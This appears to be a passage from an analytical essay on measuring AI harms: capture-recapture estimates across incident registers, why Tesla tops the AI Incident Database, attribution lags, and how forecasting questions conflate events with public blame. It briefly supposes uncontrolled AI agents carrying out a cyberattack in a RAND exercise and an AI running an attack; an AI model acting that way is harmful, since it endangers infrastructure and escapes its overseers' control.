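Counting recognized disasters lets us estimate λp, the rate of disasters multiplied by the probability that each is recognized, but not λ or p separately. Nine recognized disasters in ten years could mean that one happens each year and the public recognizes 90% of them, or that nine happen each year and it recognizes 10%. Counting for another decade would improve the estimate of λp but still wouldn't separate λ from p.

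If two lists of the same kind of event are independent, the share of the second list's entries that also appear in the first estimates the share of all events that the first list caught. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many patients a disease registry has missed.

No suitable pair of lists of AI disasters seems to exist, but the AI systems that governments use do appear on overlapping lists. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compared Norway's national inventory with an international repository called PSTW and found 48 systems in both. Those 48 made up 73.8% of PSTW's Norwegian entries and 26.8% of the national inventory, so the lists contained about 65 and 179 systems, or 196 different systems in total. If the lists were independent, the national inventory would include about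 74% of all such systems in Norway. The total would then be about 242, with about 46 on neither list.

The same calculation gives a much stranger answer for France. The two French lists together contain 183 systems but have only 17 in common, which implies a total of about 565. The lists may have missed two-thirds of France's systems between them. But they may also define an AI system differently, or the researchers may have failed to match some entries that described the same system. Either problem reduces the overlap and makes the estimated total too high.

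Lists of AI incidents probably have the opposite problem, because they rely on the same newspapers. Suppose AI causes 1,000 serious harms and newspapers report 100 of them. Two databases each independently include 60 of those 100, so they have about 36 in common. The method then gives an estimate of 60 × 60 / 36 = 100 harms, which is the number the newspapers reported and leaves out the other 900.

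Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. Some databases also copy from each other. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents, had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024. Those 25 would increase the overlap between AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database without showing that either had good coverage.

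Aviation researchers have much better data but a similar problem. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which merges accident records from 128 sources, found the largest overlap, 3,354 events, between two global compilations. Overlap was also high between accident investigators' records and compilations that rewrite their reports. A compilation that copies every report from one investigator would make that investigator's records look complete, even if both had missed many accidents.

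Researchers would do better to compare records of harm that are collected in different ways, such as insurance claims and police files. Developers' internal incident records would be especially useful because they don't depend on journalists, but Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders can't analyse records that developers keep private.

With several sources, researchers can compare which ones recorded each incident. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) combines this information with the number of deaths in each incident to estimate how many fatal incidents and deaths no system reported. A similar study of AI harms could separate large incidents from small ones.

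None of these methods works well for harms that had almost no chance of appearing in any list. If a doctor never mentions a chatbot, the patient's insurance claim won't mention it either. Researchers could instead choose harmful events at random and investigate each one for AI involvement, whether or not anyone suspected it. If they found that AI contributed to ten of 200 large computer failures, and the public had recognized its role in only one of those ten, they could estimate a recognition probability of about 10%. This would be expensive, and ten cases would leave a wide margin of error, but the databases can't provide this estimate.

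### Why Tesla ranked first

Tesla had more entries than any other deployer in the version of the AI Incident Database that Agarwal and Nene studied, with 39 of the 657 incidents. Facebook had 36, Google 28 and Cruise 12.

Tesla may rank highly because its driver-assistance software caused a lot of serious harm. Many people used it at high speed, and some of them stopped watching the road. Tesla would also rank highly if its harms were just unusually easy to see. A crash is sudden and leaves wreckage, police usually attend, American carmakers must report certain crashes to a regulator, and newspapers readily cover Tesla.

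Both explanations are probably partly true, and we can't tell from the ranking how much each contributes. If the database captured 80% of the harms linked to Tesla and 5% of those linked to Facebook, Tesla's 39 entries would represent about 49 harms and Facebook's 36 would represent 720.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes. Companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible, and one independent research site supplies the largest share of records. The paper therefore doesn't use the counts to estimate how risky a company's products are.

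Tesla has since lost first place in at least one larger collection. Allmendinger and colleagues linked more incidents to OpenAI than to any company that files reports with the US securities regulator, except Google's owner, Alphabet. Tesla files such reports, so it ranked third at best. This doesn't show that Teslas became safer, because the newer study merged three databases and counted developers as well as deployers, and chatbots had become far more popular by then.

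### Whether large disasters get past the filters

A sceptic could reasonably say that a 10% recognition probability makes sense for phone fraud but not for disasters. Police, intelligence agencies and journalists from many countries would investigate a disaster that killed thousands of people, and they would surely find out if AI had been involved.

This is right about detection, since nobody overlooked the strike at Minab, the ground stop or COVID-19. But attribution was much less reliable. Outsiders had good evidence of which missile had hit the school within about a week of the Minab strike, but the first report that investigators blamed over-reliance on AI came more than seven months after the attack. There is still no agreed explanation of how COVID-19 began, even though it killed millions of people.

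Severity helped much more when police had a suspect and could search his devices, as they did within six days of the Las Vegas explosion. Investigations of severe disasters usually get more money and time, but these help little if the important records are gone or a government keeps them secret.

Public pressure can also produce early explanations that need revising. Iseminger (2026), in *FAA Ground Stop 2026 Cause*, cites CBS News reporting that government sources thought the problem was limited to Cisco routers made between 2001 and 2006. The later dispute was mostly about a newly installed Hewlett Packard Enterprise device.

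The "robot insurgency" exercise at RAND assumes much quicker attribution. In each of its four runs, participants first faced a massive cyberattack that the US government was struggling to attribute. The organizers had decided that participants would learn about a week later, in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

The model can show how much the sceptic's argument would change the order. This table keeps A at two disasters a year and B at one every two years, but lets severity improve recognition:

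| Recognition probabilities | A recognized first, no lag | With a one-year lag in A | With a six-year lag in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in A, 90% in B | 31% | 20% | 2% |
| 50% in A, 100% in B | 67% | 40% | 3% |
| 100% in both | 80% | 49% | 4% |

If severity raised recognition in A from 10% to 50%, the public would usually get the order right as long as it recognized A's disasters quickly. But if recognition in A lagged by a year, B would again be more likely to appear first. Even if the public eventually recognized every disaster in both fields, a one-year lag in A would make the two about equally likely to appear first. The sceptic therefore has to show that severity makes investigations fast as well as thorough, and the anthrax and Minab cases suggest that it often doesn't.

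Lags matter less when disasters are rare. If both fields had a tenth as many disasters and the public recognized them all, a one-year lag would only reduce A's chance of coming first from 80% to 76%. The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest for catastrophes so large that one might happen every few decades, but the first recognized AI disaster will more likely be one that kills tens or hundreds of people.

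### Forecasting questions that depend on public blame

Forecasting sites ask people to estimate the chance of an event and later decide whether it happened. To make that decision easy, they often base it on what officials or journalists have reported. The forecasts then estimate λp, even if readers take them as estimates of λ.

In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (Metaculus, 2023), dschwarz and will_aldred asked whether such a disaster would be "widely attributed to an AI cyberattack" before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and the question resolved No. This shows that no such attribution became widespread, but it's weaker evidence that AI played no part in any attack on that scale, because the victims might not have known.

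The wording could also count a disaster that AI didn't cause. The Microsoft outage cost about $7 billion by one estimate, far above the threshold. If most people had believed the early rumours about rogue AI and cyberattacks, a similar question for 2026 could have resolved Yes even though a Windows defect caused the outage.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) required two attributions. Credible reports had to describe an attack as "AI-enabled" or similar, and a government, major security company or comparable body had to link it to a state. The attack also had to disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. The final forecast was 4%, and the question resolved No.

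A forecaster who gave 4% could have thought an attack was much more likely than that. They might have put the chance of a state using AI to cause such a disruption at 20%, and expected reporters to recognize AI's role half the time and investigators to blame a state in 40% of those cases. Multiplying the three gives 4%. A government that read the forecast as the chance of an attack would have underestimated the danger by a factor of five.

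The deadline was also a problem because the question resolved on the day it closed, after being open for 194 days. Anthropic published the GTG-1002 case about two months after noticing it. At that pace, an attack noticed in June 2026 would have become public too late to count.

Under the question's criteria, AI-written phishing emails could count as substantial use of AI, and a news report that called the attack "AI-powered" was enough evidence of AI use. An ordinary attack with AI-written emails could therefore have counted, while a sophisticated attack that used AI could have been missed if nobody traced it to AI.

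Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* has stricter criteria than its title suggests. Bettors on the site, who use play money, put the chance at 73%. The question resolves Yes only if there is an official report, or a credible finding in a major news outlet, that a deployed AI system was a primary cause. It resolves No if nobody has documented such a case by the start of 2036, so a disaster in 2034 that investigators first attributed to AI in 2037 wouldn't count.

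The question's creator later decided that deaths from self-driving cars could be added up over the years, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. This makes it much more likely that a Yes will come from a field where such deaths are visible. Crash reports would make it fairly easy to count 1,000 road deaths. An AI system that chose targets in a war might contribute to far more deaths, but its records would probably be secret.

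Forecasting sites have good reason to use public reports, since a question that nobody can settle is useless. But they could ask separately how likely an event is to happen and how likely the public is to recognize it within a year. They could also wait several years after the deadline to resolve the first question, or ask a panel of investigators to judge it. Some events would remain unknown, but readers would be less likely to mistake a lack of recognition for safety.

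### Recognition and warning shots

In AI governance, a warning shot is a harmful event that falls short of the worst catastrophe and persuades governments to prevent that catastrophe. A large death toll may not be enough, because the event also has to come early enough for governments to respond and be sudden, shocking and surprising enough to change people's minds. People have to believe that AI caused it and react by wanting to restrain AI development. Someone also needs to have a workable policy ready.

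A disaster can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A pandemic that began with a chatbot's help would be terrifying, but investigators might never discover the chatbot's role, and scientists would probably use AI to develop the vaccine. If an AI's developer disclosed that it had run a cyberattack, people could learn about the attack quickly, but they might respond by buying more AI for defence. A military that used AI to strike targets faster could make its rivals want the same system.

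A false attribution could also serve as a warning shot, because the political response depends on the belief that AI was responsible. Governments might then pass a useful law for a bad reason, but they could also regulate the wrong product. If the attribution were later corrected, people might be less willing to believe the next warning.

Suppose governments have five years to act, and each recognized disaster has a 20% chance of causing them to adopt an effective policy. With the earlier numbers and no lags, field A would have about ten disasters in that time and an 18% chance of prompting such a policy. Field B would have two or three disasters and a 36% chance. Disasters in field B would therefore be twice as likely to lead to a policy, despite being a quarter as common, and that policy might not address field A.
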